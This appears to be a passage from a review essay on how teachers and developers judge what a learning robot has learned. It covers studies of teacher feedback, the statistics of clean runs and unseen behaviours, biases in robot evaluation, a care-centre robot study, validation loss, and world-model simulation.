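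Teachers state their beliefs directly in this method, whereas Sena and Howard inferred them from teaching. But a teacher's rating and the robot's performance are not quite on the same scale. A robot that guesses at random among three bins has a performance of about 0.33. If its teacher correctly says that it has learned nothing, she gives a rating of 0, which the formula counts as an underestimate of 0.33. A rating for a whole rule also doesn't show which objects the teacher expects the robot to get wrong.

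The alternative is to ask for specific predictions. Ramaraj uses a person's ability to predict a robot's behaviour as a proxy for the quality of that person's mental model. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a study in which people learn the policies of two simulated robots, including a taxi that delivers packages, and then predict the robots' actions in new environments.

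In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the effect of feedback depended on how the robot started out.

| Robot at the start | Discrepancy with feedback | Learning with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No preference among rules | Smaller for both rules | No difference |
| Strong preference for the nearest bin | No significant reduction reported | Better |
| No shape feature | Smaller for the outer-ring rule | Worse |

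In the first condition, feedback made participants more confident in the robot while its performance stayed the same, so they must have been underestimating it before. In the third condition, participants had overestimated how well the robot had learned the shape rule, and feedback made them less confident that it had learned it. The simulated teachers had overestimated the robot, but the real teachers, without feedback, rated capable and incapable robots too similarly.

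The robot that preferred the nearest bin benefited because its wrong guesses showed the participants what to teach. They gave it more examples from the outer ring, where its preference was wrong. They did the same for the robot with no shape feature, and gave it more examples overall, until they realised that it could not learn the rule. The extra examples seem to have done harm. The robot had to explain the outer ring by some feature other than shape, which may have pushed it towards a worse rule.

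The round with feedback always came second, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. But practice alone can't explain why learning got worse in the third condition.

Some participants got a simpler version of the feedback, in which the robot always moved at the same speed. They found it easier to know when to stop teaching than participants with the full version did, and the robot learned roughly as well. But they tended to overestimate how well it knew the outer-ring rule, possibly because they took its constant speed as a sign that its confidence was constant too.

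### When teachers misread the signal

In the online experiment, the robot said which bin it had in mind. Huang and colleagues also tried a more natural signal with a PR2, a human-sized robot with two arms and a movable head. When a teacher picked up an object, the PR2 turned its head towards the bin it expected her to choose. Seventeen students taught it the same two rules, and it always started with the preference for the nearest bin. The researchers did not explain the head movements because they wanted to see whether people would understand them unaided.

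Nine participants realised that the gaze had to do with the robot's idea of the sorting rule. The other eight thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from or acknowledging the example. One of the bins stood straight in front of the robot, so a glance down at it looked like a nod.

For the nine who understood, the results resembled those of the online experiment. They gave more examples from the outer ring, the robot learned better, and their discrepancy on the inner-ring rule fell. For the other eight, feedback changed none of this. Yet they too said the feedback made it easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching. If a teacher mistakes a wrong guess for a nod, the signal can make her more confident but no more accurate.

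Huang and colleagues describe these results only as trends because they had so few participants, all young and from one university. The finding about misplaced confidence is particularly uncertain, since it rests on two of seven questions put to eight people. Almost nobody noticed that the robot's head moved at different speeds, so in this study the head's speed did not convey the robot's confidence to either group.

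### Comparing the lesson with the intention

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer approach the gap from a different direction in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*. They compare what the teacher meant to teach with what the robot learned from the same example. Their Mental Model Mismatch score for one example is

S = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned) / (concepts learned)

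The score is 0 if the teacher intended everything that the robot learned, and 1 if she intended none of it or if the robot learned nothing. The system bases its feedback on the average score over all the examples so far.

In the experiment, 150 people taught a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle similar to Sudoku, with tokens that varied in colour, shape and size. On each of up to 25 turns, the teacher laid out three tokens and described what she intended to teach in at most ten words. The robot received the tokens but not the description. Three blue tokens taught it the concept "blue", and three tokens of different shapes taught it that shapes must differ. GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model, matched each description to a list of possible concepts.

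The formula doesn't match one of the paper's examples. A teacher intends to show different shapes and colours, but lays out two circles and a square, each in a different colour. The robot learns only that colours must differ. It has learned one concept, which she intended, so the formula gives a score of 0, or perfect alignment. The paper gives 0.5, the result of dividing by the two concepts she intended. The choice of divisor matters because a teacher who believes she has taught two concepts overestimates a robot that has learned only one. The printed formula misses this error unless the robot learned nothing, and mainly detects concepts the robot picked up by accident.

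Richter and colleagues acknowledge that intentions also differ from beliefs. A teacher can intend to teach a concept and suspect that she has failed. The score therefore measures R̃ less directly than asking her what the robot knows would, but a computer can calculate the score after every example without interrupting the lesson.

Each of three groups had 50 participants. The first received feedback based on the mismatch score, the second heard only whether the robot had learned anything, and the third received neither. Every five turns, all participants saw the robot try to fill in the puzzle. Participants in the first group taught an average of 10.52 of the 13 possible concepts, compared with 9.54 in the second and 8.88 in the third. The first group's advantage over the third is fairly convincing. Its advantage over the second was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test, which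 looks for a difference in only one direction, and would not have been significant in the usual two-sided test.

Richter and colleagues have a plausible explanation for such an advantage. Suppose a teacher wrongly thinks the robot learns from the order of the tokens. She lays out a small, a medium and a large token to teach it "from small to large", but the robot learns that sizes must differ. From simple feedback, she learns that the robot learned something, which seems to confirm her theory. Feedback based on her intention is negative, so she has a reason to try something else.

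They also conclude that the first group came to understand the robot better, because its members taught more concepts as the session went on. But the participants did not report this. When they rated from 1 to 5 whether they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned, the first group averaged 2.06, slightly below the 2.24 and 2.28 of the other two. Frustration averaged more than 4.2 in every group. Participants also tended to agree that the robot had visual limitations, although the program read the tokens exactly. They may have blamed its vision for failures caused by its learning rule. Feedback can evidently improve teaching by steering people away from methods that don't work, even if they never learn why those methods fail.

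### Signs of learning when nothing changes

Teachers also have assumptions about when learning happens. Dallas and colleagues trace two of these to constructivism, a theory of education in which learners build knowledge from experience. A teacher of people expects the learner to retain something from every experience, including a failed attempt, and to adjust during the lesson. A robot that learns only after the session, or not at all, doesn't meet these expectations, but its behaviour can suggest that it does.

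In their 2026 review, Dallas and colleagues discuss several studies in which the robot's model never changed. In three of them, scripted movements, gaze and quick responses made the robot seem to adapt. People changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing, but none of this affected what the robot did later. Dallas and colleagues call this an illusion of perceived learning. They also describe an illusion of influence, in which teachers decide when and how to give feedback but the robot ignores it or replays a fixed movement. Letting people correct a robot in more ways, such as by touch or speech, did not help, and may have made it harder to notice that nothing was changing.

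A false impression can also coincide with better teaching. In another study in the review, the robot learned only after all the demonstrations were over, but in one condition it moved to a new position between demonstrations, as if it were choosing what to learn next. Participants in that condition considered varied demonstrations more important. Their demonstrations were more varied, and the robot performed better. The new positions may have added variety by themselves, so the participants' beliefs may not have caused the improvement.

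The review covers 20 papers selected from the 195 in one reference list, and Dallas and colleagues do not present it as systematic. The evidence for the illusion of learning comes from a handful of these papers. Changes in how people demonstrate are also indirect evidence of what they believed, because people slow down and exaggerate for anyone who seems to be paying attention. None of the 20 papers involved a robot that learned purely continuously, so the review cannot show whether teachers would judge such a robot more accurately.

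### From belief to the next step in teaching

A teacher's belief affects the robot only through what she does next. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) examined this step in *Teaching is a Process*. Their participants were the same 34 people who had watched the cleaning robot and the arm, so the results are not independent of the earlier study. After each of six videos, participants described how they would help the robot learn. The researchers sorted the 204 answers into a framework called TOSS, for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies.

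A trigger is something in the robot's behaviour that prompts the teacher to act. The objective is what she wants to change, the signal is how she tries to change it, and the strategy is her general approach. One participant wanted to encourage shorter, more precise movements (the objective) because the arm had sometimes lurched sideways (the trigger). The signal was corrective advice, and the strategy was to coach the robot as it worked.

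Whether something counts as a trigger depends on what the teacher already believes. According to Hilpert and colleagues, she judges whether the behaviour is a pattern or a single event, whether to compare it with the robot's past behaviour or with the demands of the task, and whether she wants more or less of it. If the plant-picking robot misses a plant at the back of the tray, a teacher who thinks it has mastered the tray may dismiss this as a slip. One who suspects it can't reach the back row will demonstrate there. A third may be pleased because the hand came closer than last time.

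In many answers, participants assumed that the robot could take in facts, and wanted to give it a map of the room or tell it where the vases were. Hilpert and colleagues infer that people expect a robot to have an internal model of the world that they can add information to. A policy that learns only from recorded movements cannot use such information, so a teacher can correctly identify what the robot is missing and still choose a method that cannot supply it.

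Other participants would have changed the robot, for example by adding a sensor, or made the task easier. Some would have left it alone to explore. When participants thought the robot had mastered the task, they saw no need to do anything more. "I think the robot has it all," one said. In learning from demonstration, a robot gets no more data once its teacher believes this.

The participants only described what they would do, and had no robot to respond to them. The framework classifies their answers but does not predict which belief leads to which response. Still, some answers show how a sensible approach to teaching could preserve a shortcut. One participant wanted the medicine always to start from a fixed point, and another would "not move anything around after it started to learn the optimal path". Keeping the setup fixed might be considerate towards a human beginner, but it would also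 hide a mistake such as "take the left cup".

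## What repeated deployment reveals and what it leaves unseen

Once a teacher thinks the robot has learned the task, she puts it to work, and every plant it picks is another trial she can watch. A few weeks of use give her far more trials than any lesson did. They are more likely to correct her belief if she watches many of them and if the conditions closely match those the robot will meet later.

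### What a clean run establishes

Suppose the robot fails in a fraction p of trials, and the outcome of one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. High failure rates make a long clean run unlikely, so a teacher who has seen one can rule out the rates that would have made it too unlikely. If she sets the threshold at 5 per cent, the highest rate she can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

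p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this the 95 per cent upper confidence bound. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n unless the run is very short. The last column of the table assumes 25 seconds per trial, as with Sena and Howard's plant tray.

| Successes, with no failures | Upper bound on failure rate | 3/n | Time spent watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 8 minutes |
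| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 21 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 2 hours 5 minutes |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A robot that has succeeded 20 times in a row may never fail, but a robot that fails in 13.9 per cent of trials would also produce such a run one time in twenty. One failure in 50 trials raises the bound from 5.8 to 9.1 per cent. Sena and Howard's teachers had time to watch about 36 attempts. If all 36 had succeeded, on plants picked at random, the bound would have been 8 per cent.

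This calculation leaves out the teacher's prior expectations. Some robotics researchers use a Bayesian version that includes a mild expectation. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and after s successes in n trials describes the rate with the distribution Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1). An observer who uses this method begins with two imaginary trials, one success and one failure, compared with ten each for the optimist and the sceptic. After 20 real successes, she expects the robot to succeed 95 per cent of the time and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it fails more than 13.3 per cent of the time, which is close to the 13.9 per cent in the table.

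Most robots have mixed results, and these leave even more room for error. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots that do many tasks, runs ten trials per task. It warns that a success rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way, and recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task, which reduces the margin to about 10. In *HAF-VLA* (2026), which tests control methods for humanoid robots, one policy completed a task in 3 of 10 real trials, a result compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists such intervals for every possible result of ten trials, and even ten successes are compatible with a true rate of 72 per cent.

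### Behaviours that have not appeared yet

A failure rate counts a missed grasp and a collision the same way. To know which failures a rate of 2 per cent could include, a teacher needs to know what kinds of behaviour the policy can produce, and rare kinds take a long time to appear.

If a behaviour occurs in one trial in 1,000, the teacher has an 82 per cent chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of not seeing it in 200 trials. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, she would have to watch about 3,000 trials, which would take nearly 21 hours at the tray. To find it sooner, she would have to search for it deliberately.

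She might accept one behaviour that rare, but a policy can have many of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy has 50 odd behaviours and each occurs in one trial in 1,000. About one trial in twenty will show one of them. In 200 trials the teacher can expect to see about 9 of the 50. The next trial has about a 4.1 per cent chance of showing one of the other 41. Each will look like a fluke, although surprises as a group are fairly regular.

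In practice she doesn't know how many odd behaviours there are or how often each occurs. The Good–Turing estimate gets around this by using only what she has seen:

chance that the next trial shows a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of trials)

According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), I. J. Good and Alan Turing arrived at the idea while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. It works because a kind that has appeared once could easily not have appeared at all. Suppose a kind has probability q. The chance that it is absent from n trials and then turns up in the next is q(1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n trials is nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, which differs from the first expression only by a factor of 1 − q, and that factor is almost 1 for a rare kind. Adding up over all kinds gives the estimate.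 In the example with 50 unusual behaviours, the teacher can expect to see 8.2 of them exactly once, and dividing by the 200 trials again gives 4.1 per cent.

Suppose that in 200 real trials she has recorded four kinds of behaviour exactly once each. The robot knocked over a pot, lifted two plants together, stopped halfway to the bin, and put a plant back in the tray. The estimated chance of a new kind of behaviour on the next trial is 4/200, or 2 per cent, so she should expect something new once or twice over the next 100 plants. The estimate includes harmless behaviour, such as taking a different route to the bin, and does not measure how likely a new failure is or how bad it would be.

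The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that in the worst case the average squared error after n trials is about 0.61/n, which for 200 trials means a typical error of 5.5 percentage points. A robot that mostly repeats a few behaviours is far from that worst case, but the teacher should still not treat 2 and 3 per cent as different. The estimate is zero whenever she has seen no kind exactly once, but there may still be kinds she has not seen.

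The estimate also covers all the unseen kinds together, rather than each one separately. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* notes that most results in this area have the same limitation, and treats the probability of each unseen outcome as a separate problem. If the teacher is worried about a particular behaviour, such as the arm swinging towards her face, she can apply the earlier formula to it. After 200 trials without that behaviour, the upper bound on its frequency is 1.5 per cent, which may be too high to reassure her.

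The estimate depends on how the teacher sorts trials into kinds. If she records every failed grasp as "a miss", she will soon stop recording anything new. If she counts each angle of approach as a separate kind, nearly every trial will be new and the estimate will approach 100 per cent. The useful categories are those that would change what she does next, but she has to choose them before she knows what the robot can do. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by counting the situations a machine-learning system meets. It extends the Good–Turing idea from situations with no data to situations with less data than a chosen minimum, on the grounds that a single example is rarely enough for reliable performance. The method is meant for sensing devices, and a teacher using it on a robot would still have to decide which situations count as the same.

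### How ordinary use breaks the assumptions

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and are drawn from the conditions in which the robot will be used. A teacher watching a working robot rarely gets such trials, partly because of her own reasonable decisions.

The teacher tends to use the robot where she expects it to work. If she has watched 50 successes, all with plants in the front half of the tray, the failure rate there is probably below 5.8 per cent. But if half of the future plants are at the back, where she has watched no trials, the overall failure rate could be as high as 53 per cent.

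In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) tested a two-armed robot that cleans up a spill. The robot succeeded in 80 per cent of 50 trials with a white towel and a short blue mug, as in its training, but in 28 per cent with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. Someone who used the robot only with the familiar towel and mug could do so for months without discovering this difference.

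Researchers also choose their test conditions, though for different reasons. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. The team, at the Toyota Research Institute, aimed for tasks on which the policies would succeed about half the time and avoided changes that would make a large number of starting situations fail, because a test that every policy passes or fails can't show which is better. This is sensible for a comparison, but the team points out that absolute success rates can easily rise or fall with the difficulty of the task, so they don't predict how often a robot will fail in someone's kitchen.

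Trials that look separate may also be near copies. In one condition, the team ran 50 trials per policy with new objects, using at least five new versions of each important object. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, argues that the evidence for a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of trials. Suppose a robot picks up five new mugs ten times each without a failure. If we count 50 independent trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is 5.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If we count five mugs, the bound is 45 per cent, so the robot may be unable to handle nearly half of the other mugs it will meet. The same applies to starting positions. When Snyder and colleagues tested a robot that folds towels, the 50 trials for each policy came from five starting situations, repeated ten times each.

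A teacher who sees the robot's hand heading for the edge of the tray will stop it, and her estimate of the failure rate then depends on how she counts the interrupted trial. If she interrupts 5 trials out of 50 and the rest succeed, she may leave the 5 out because the robot never finished them. She then has 45 successes, no failures and an upper bound of 6.4 per cent on the failure rate. If she counts them as failures, the observed failure rate is 10 per cent and the bound is about 20. Either way, she protects the plants by intervening but can't learn whether the robot would have broken the tray or backed away and tried again, as the simulated humanoid did after a missed grasp.

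The choice of when to end a trial can by itself change the measured success rate. The TRI LBM Team found that its robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation, the opposite of what it expected. The simulation ended every trial at a fixed time, whereas a person decided when to end the real ones. When the team applied the same time limit to the real trials, their success rate was about as low as in simulation.

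Moving the robot changes its working conditions, and the effect on its performance may be hard to detect. Snyder and colleagues tested Octo, an openly available policy, on putting a carrot on a plate in a toy kitchen. It succeeded in 68 of 100 trials when other objects cluttered the scene in about one trial in five, and in 59 of another 100 when they did so in about two in five. None of the statistical tests could establish whether the clutter had made a difference. If the true success rates were 68 and 59 per cent, detecting the difference reliably would take a test planned for up to 500 trials in each setting. A grower who moves the arm to a busier bench would need a very long record to notice a decline of that size.

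Retraining replaces the policy that produced the old trials, so those trials may misrepresent how the robot now performs. Snyder and colleagues tested the towel-folding robot at two points in the same training run. Its success rate rose from 56 per cent to 92 per cent after 70,000 further training steps on the same demonstrations. Further training can also make a policy worse. When the TRI LBM Team trained a broad policy further on turning a cup upside down, its success rate in simulation fell substantially, to 33.5 per cent. In 89 of the 200 trials the robot never left its starting position. The team didn't observe this behaviour with altered lighting, colours and camera positions, so testing only under those supposedly harder conditions would have missed it.

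If a teacher has seen 100 successes from the old policy and 20 from the retrained one, the upper bound on the new policy's failure rate is 13.9 per cent, although combining the runs would suggest 2.5 per cent. The old trials provide some information about the new policy if the two are similar, but she usually can't tell how similar they are. If a robot updates continuously, no single version accumulates a long run of trials. Even retraining on identical data can change the policy, and the TRI LBM Team states that its results describe only the policies it tested and don't account for this variation.

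Some of these biases can make the robot look less capable than it is. A teacher may give it the awkward plants and pick the easy ones herself, or interrupt a trial that would have succeeded. The measurements come from laboratories, so they show how large the effects can be but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

### How researchers test robots now

Snyder and colleagues say researchers usually run between 10 and 60 real trials per setting, because someone has to reset the scene after each one and large policies run slowly. The TRI LBM Team ran 50 real trials, or 200 in simulation, for almost every combination of task, policy and condition. In total, the team reports about 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

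It also took steps to make the trials independent and fair. The people running the robot didn't know which policy they were testing. They ran every policy in random order from each starting situation, so that a change in daylight, for example, wouldn't favour one policy. They arranged the objects by matching the live camera picture to a stored image. Other people then rechecked about 27 per cent of a set of nearly 2,700 recorded trials, and disagreed with the original judgement of success in 2.31 per cent of cases. Scoring errors of that size would make failure rates near 1 per cent difficult to measure, however many trials the team ran.

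The main result, combined across tasks, was that policies trained broadly and then on one task outperformed policies trained on that task alone. The broadly trained policies needed a third to a fifth of the data for the new task to reach the same performance. The team could detect many of the differences only because its samples were larger than usual, and it warns that other robotics papers may be reporting statistical noise. After the real trials, the team discovered that a programming error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Repeating the trials would have been too expensive, so it checked the effect of the error in a smaller simulated experiment. The difference was small in ordinary conditions, but the corrected policy did better in altered ones.

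*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticizes the team for not deriving its figures of 50 and 200 from a required precision. The survey recommends about 100 real trials for each reported success rate, which keeps the margin of error within 10 percentage points. By that standard, 50 trials are too few for a precise rate, though they can be enough to show that one policy is much better than another.

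For such comparisons, a fixed number of trials is often wasteful. If one policy succeeds nearly every time and the other hardly ever, ten trials each may be enough to tell which is better. Researchers could save trials by checking after each one and stopping as soon as the difference looks significant, but two equally good policies will sometimes differ by luck, and repeated checks make it more likely that such a difference will be mistaken for a real one. Snyder and colleagues' method, Sequential Testing for Efficient Policy Comparison, allows repeated checks while controlling this risk. The researcher chooses in advance the maximum number of trials and the acceptable chance of a false conclusion. If she chooses 50 trials and a 5 per cent chance, each check may add at most 0.1 percentage points to that chance. The method calculates beforehand which combinations of successes are decisive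 at each point.

The test would have settled the comparison of the two towel-folding policies after 19 trials of each instead of 50, and the comparison of the two towels and mugs after 8. For the carrot it reached no decision. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this kind of test to finer measures than success or failure. The test can also compare one policy in two settings, so a teacher could use it to check whether her robot still works as well after a move. But stopping early gives her fewer chances to see rare behaviour. A behaviour that occurs in one trial in twenty has a 66 per cent chance of not appearing in 8 trials.

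Another approach is to let other people choose the conditions. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested seven policies at seven universities, all on the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator arranged her own scene, wrote an instruction, and ran two policies in turn from closely matched starting situations, without knowing which policies they were. She scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and said which she preferred and why. The project collected 612 comparisons. To get a standard for judging the rankings, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 trials.

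The ranking from the paired comparisons came closer to this standard than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with 17 tasks and 44 trials per policy. The comparisons had some advantage because the standard used the same tasks and scenes. Still, hundreds of instructions in dozens of scenes give a policy many more opportunities to go wrong than tests on one laboratory's usual table. Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score and still preferred one, for example because it moved more confidently. Recording only success would have lost this information.

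RoboArena reduces the bias towards familiar conditions, but its evaluators pick tasks that interest them, so its trials are not a sample of any particular person's future use. A grower can't tell from a ranking how often the best policy will fail at her bench. RoboArena also leaves out policies that proved dangerous early on, because a trained evaluator first tries each new policy in a few scenes, ready to intervene, and only those that pass go on to the other evaluators. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticises RoboArena for reporting no confidence intervals.

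None of these evaluations is large enough to find rare behaviour reliably. A behaviour that occurs in one trial in 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of staying unseen through 50 real trials. Each policy in RoboArena had 612 trials, which still leaves a 54 per cent chance of missing it.

### Five weeks with a robot in a care centre

People who work beside a robot every day may become more confident that they understand it, whether or not their understanding improves. *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants who shared a rehabilitation unit with a wheeled robot for five weeks. The robot patrolled patients' rooms and alerted the staff by phone if it detected someone lying on the floor, someone standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open. In that time it travelled more than 78 km and entered 7,656 rooms.

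The paper doesn't describe this robot learning anything. The staff scheduled its patrols through an app and never gave it demonstrations. Gebellí and colleagues divide its features into "learnable" and "unlearnable", but they mean learnable by the users, who could find out about a feature by following a tutorial, watching the robot work, or asking the app for an explanation. The staff were therefore trying to understand a robot that stayed the same, apart from a navigation problem that the researchers fixed in the first weeks.

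The staff filled in 105 questionnaires, at the start and then weekly. Six questions, each with five possible answers, tested their actual understanding, for example by asking what the robot does after a closed-door alarm. After each question they rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which measured their felt understanding. The researchers converted both to a scale from 0 to 1. For the 19 people who completed the questionnaire immediately before and after the tutorial, the average scores changed as follows.

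| Features | Felt understanding | Actual understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Explained in the tutorial | 0.14 to 0.53 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| Not explained in the tutorial | 0.16 to 0.41 | 0.24 to 0.30 |

The staff knew little more about the features that the tutorial left out than someone guessing among five answers, who would be right 20 per cent of the time. Their score on these features rose slightly, which could be due to chance, but their confidence more than doubled.

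The gap continued to grow with use. For features that users had no way to find out about, people who had logged more hours in the app felt they understood more (a correlation of 0.30), but their answers were less accurate (−0.40). For features they could find out about, confidence rose strongly with hours of use (0.62), but accuracy did not reliably increase (0.10). Trends were similar for weeks spent working near the robot, but none was statistically significant. Using the robot may affect confidence more than being around it does.

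The correlations come from 67 questionnaires, many of them completed by the same people, and those who used the app most may have differed from the rest to begin with. The felt and actual scores also come from different kinds of question. Gebellí and colleagues therefore compare how the two changed and advise caution when comparing their levels.

The researchers had expected actual understanding of the undisclosed features to stay the same, and were surprised that it fell. Their explanation is that the robot sometimes works in ways people wouldn't guess, and that daily use doesn't correct their wrong guesses. For example, the robot reports a closed door when it can't find a path into the room. A nurse might instead suppose that it detects the door's flat surface, and every correct alarm would be consistent with her theory. She would discover her mistake only in an unusual case, such as when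 a bed blocks an open doorway and presumably sets off the same alarm.

Many participants who said they were moderately sure of an answer also said they had guessed it. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that as people grow more comfortable with the system, they become more confident about all of it, including the parts they have only imagined. The study can't show whether this would also happen to a teacher, who gets more feedback from her robot than these nurses did. But if her robot retrained during the same five weeks, an answer that was correct in the first week might be wrong by the last.

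## Predicting and searching for behaviour not yet seen

A developer has far more information about a robot than its teacher does. She has the recordings, the trained network, and enough computing power to run the network thousands of times. She can feed the network a camera image and read off the action the robot would take. If she also fixes the random starting numbers, she will get the same action every time.

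The teacher doesn't know which images the robot will see, because they depend on its surroundings and on every action it has already taken. So although she can compute any single step exactly, she may not know how a run of a thousand steps will end.

### Error on demonstrations held back from training

The easiest way to predict a policy's success uses only the recorded demonstrations. The developer measures the policy's validation error, which is how far its actions differ from the teacher's on demonstrations held back from training. This error is the standard way to compare models elsewhere in machine learning, but it has often been a poor predictor of how well robots perform. Of the two driving programs that de Haan and colleagues describe, the worse one had the lower validation error.

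Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared it with 930 real trials. A small, cheap arm had to pick up a green ball lying among two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations: ACT, which predicts a long block of actions at once; Diffusion Policy; SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model; and π0.5. The error was the average difference between the predicted and demonstrated joint positions on 25 held-back demonstrations:

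error = (1/NHJ) Σₙ Σₕ Σⱼ |âₙₕⱼ − aₙₕⱼ|

N is the number of camera frames, H is the number of steps the policy carries out before it plans again, and J is the number of joints, here six.

More demonstrations lowered the error and raised the success rate, so error and success were correlated for each kind of policy. The rank correlations ranged from −0.23 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with more success. But the number of demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among policies of the same kind with the same number of demonstrations, the error did not predict which would succeed more often.

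When different kinds of policy were compared at 200 demonstrations, those with lower errors tended to do worse on the robot. A version of Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. This is partly due to the measure, because errors grow the further ahead a policy plans, and Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps and Diffusion Policy over 24. SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison, since both plan 50 steps. At 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 per cent of trials and π0.5 in 73 per cent.

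Nearly all of that difference came from trials in which SmolVLA's arm never left its resting position. When it did start, it succeeded 71 per cent of the time, about as often as π0.5. The unsuccessful version of Diffusion Policy stayed at rest in 96 per cent of its trials. Held-back demonstrations can't reveal this fault, because the person always moved the arm. Scores on them may even favour a policy with the fault, since the recordings begin with a short wait in which the right action is to hold still. Held-back demonstrations have about 535 frames on average, so the few frames in which the arm sets off barely affect a score averaged over all of them.

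When Cowling cut the waiting time out of the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70, while the validation error looked slightly worse. Jang and colleagues found the opposite fault in policies trained without examples of holding still. These policies started moving without an instruction. In both cases, how people began their recordings determined what the robot did at rest.

Two other numbers that developers watch during training are even less helpful. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by removing noise that the training program adds to demonstrations, and their loss measures how well they remove it. On held-back demonstrations, this loss rose to two to five times its early value during training, while the error in the actions stayed level or fell by as much as 29 per cent. The loss on the training demonstrations is misleading for comparing policies trained on different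 amounts of data. A policy trained on only 12 demonstrations can fit them almost perfectly, yet it fails most often on the robot.

The positions of the training examples were slightly more informative. Cowling located the green ball in every recording and compared its positions with the ten test positions. The two hardest test positions, with success rates of 22 and 25 per cent, were 60 and 38 mm from the nearest ball in the smallest training set. The easiest, at 45 per cent, was 9 mm away. The relationship could be due to chance, and it disappeared at 200 demonstrations, when every test position had a training example close by. Early in the lessons, though, a teacher could map the positions she has already used and put the next plant in the largest gap.

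These results come from one author, one task and one arm, in a room dimmer than the one in the recordings. The dim light contributed to the failures. With the same policies, the Diffusion Policy arm started in 16 of 50 trials in brighter light and 2 of 50 in dim light. A validation set recorded in the original light could not have shown this either.

### Different policies from the same data

Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. In ten trials each, the four policies got the arm moving 2, 3, 6 and 10 times. Their validation errors differed by about 1 per cent.

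Across all the amounts of data, SmolVLA's policies differed by more than chance in the trials would usually produce, but ACT's did not. Retraining may therefore matter much more for some kinds of policy than for others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found similar variation in simulated agents, where a new seed could reverse a preference for colour. A developer could not tell from the recordings which of the four SmolVLA policies she had.

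### Running the policy in a learned simulator

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after given actions. A developer can use one to run the robot's policy through situations it has not met, without a physical robot. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team described such a system in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025). They started with Veo 2, which generates video from text, and trained it further on robot recordings until it could generate video that matched a planned movement.

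An evaluation begins with an instruction and one picture from each of the robot's four cameras. The policy uses these to plan its next second of movement, which consists of 50 actions. The world model then generates video of what all four cameras would see during that movement, and the policy plans again from the generated pictures. These steps repeat until there are eight seconds of video, which a person watches to decide whether the robot did the task.

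An ordinary simulator needs a model of every object's shape, weight and friction, and soft objects and liquids are especially hard to model. With a video model, the developer can change the first picture instead. The team used an image editor to add objects to a photograph of the table, then used a second version of Veo to generate views of the edited scene from the other three cameras.

The team checked the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot. In familiar scenes, the world model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately. The team then tested the best version in scenes edited in one of four ways, adding a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to move. The world model predicted that the toys would reduce the success rate least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. When the team rebuilt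 the edited scenes with real objects, the results largely matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates.

The predicted rates were also consistently too low, which a correlation doesn't show. Suppose the real success rates under four changes are 80, 70, 60 and 40 per cent, and the predictions are 40, 35, 30 and 20. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is half the true value. A developer could use these predictions to decide which weakness to work on first, but not to estimate how often the robot will fail. With only four kinds of change, a high correlation can also arise by chance. Two unrelated sets of four numbers would have a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7 per cent of the time, so the ranking for this one policy is encouraging, but it could be due to chance.

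The generated videos also showed how the policy was likely to fail, which even an accurate success rate would not show. When told to move an unfamiliar object, the policy often reached for a familiar one instead. In one video, the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, and the arm reached for a banana.

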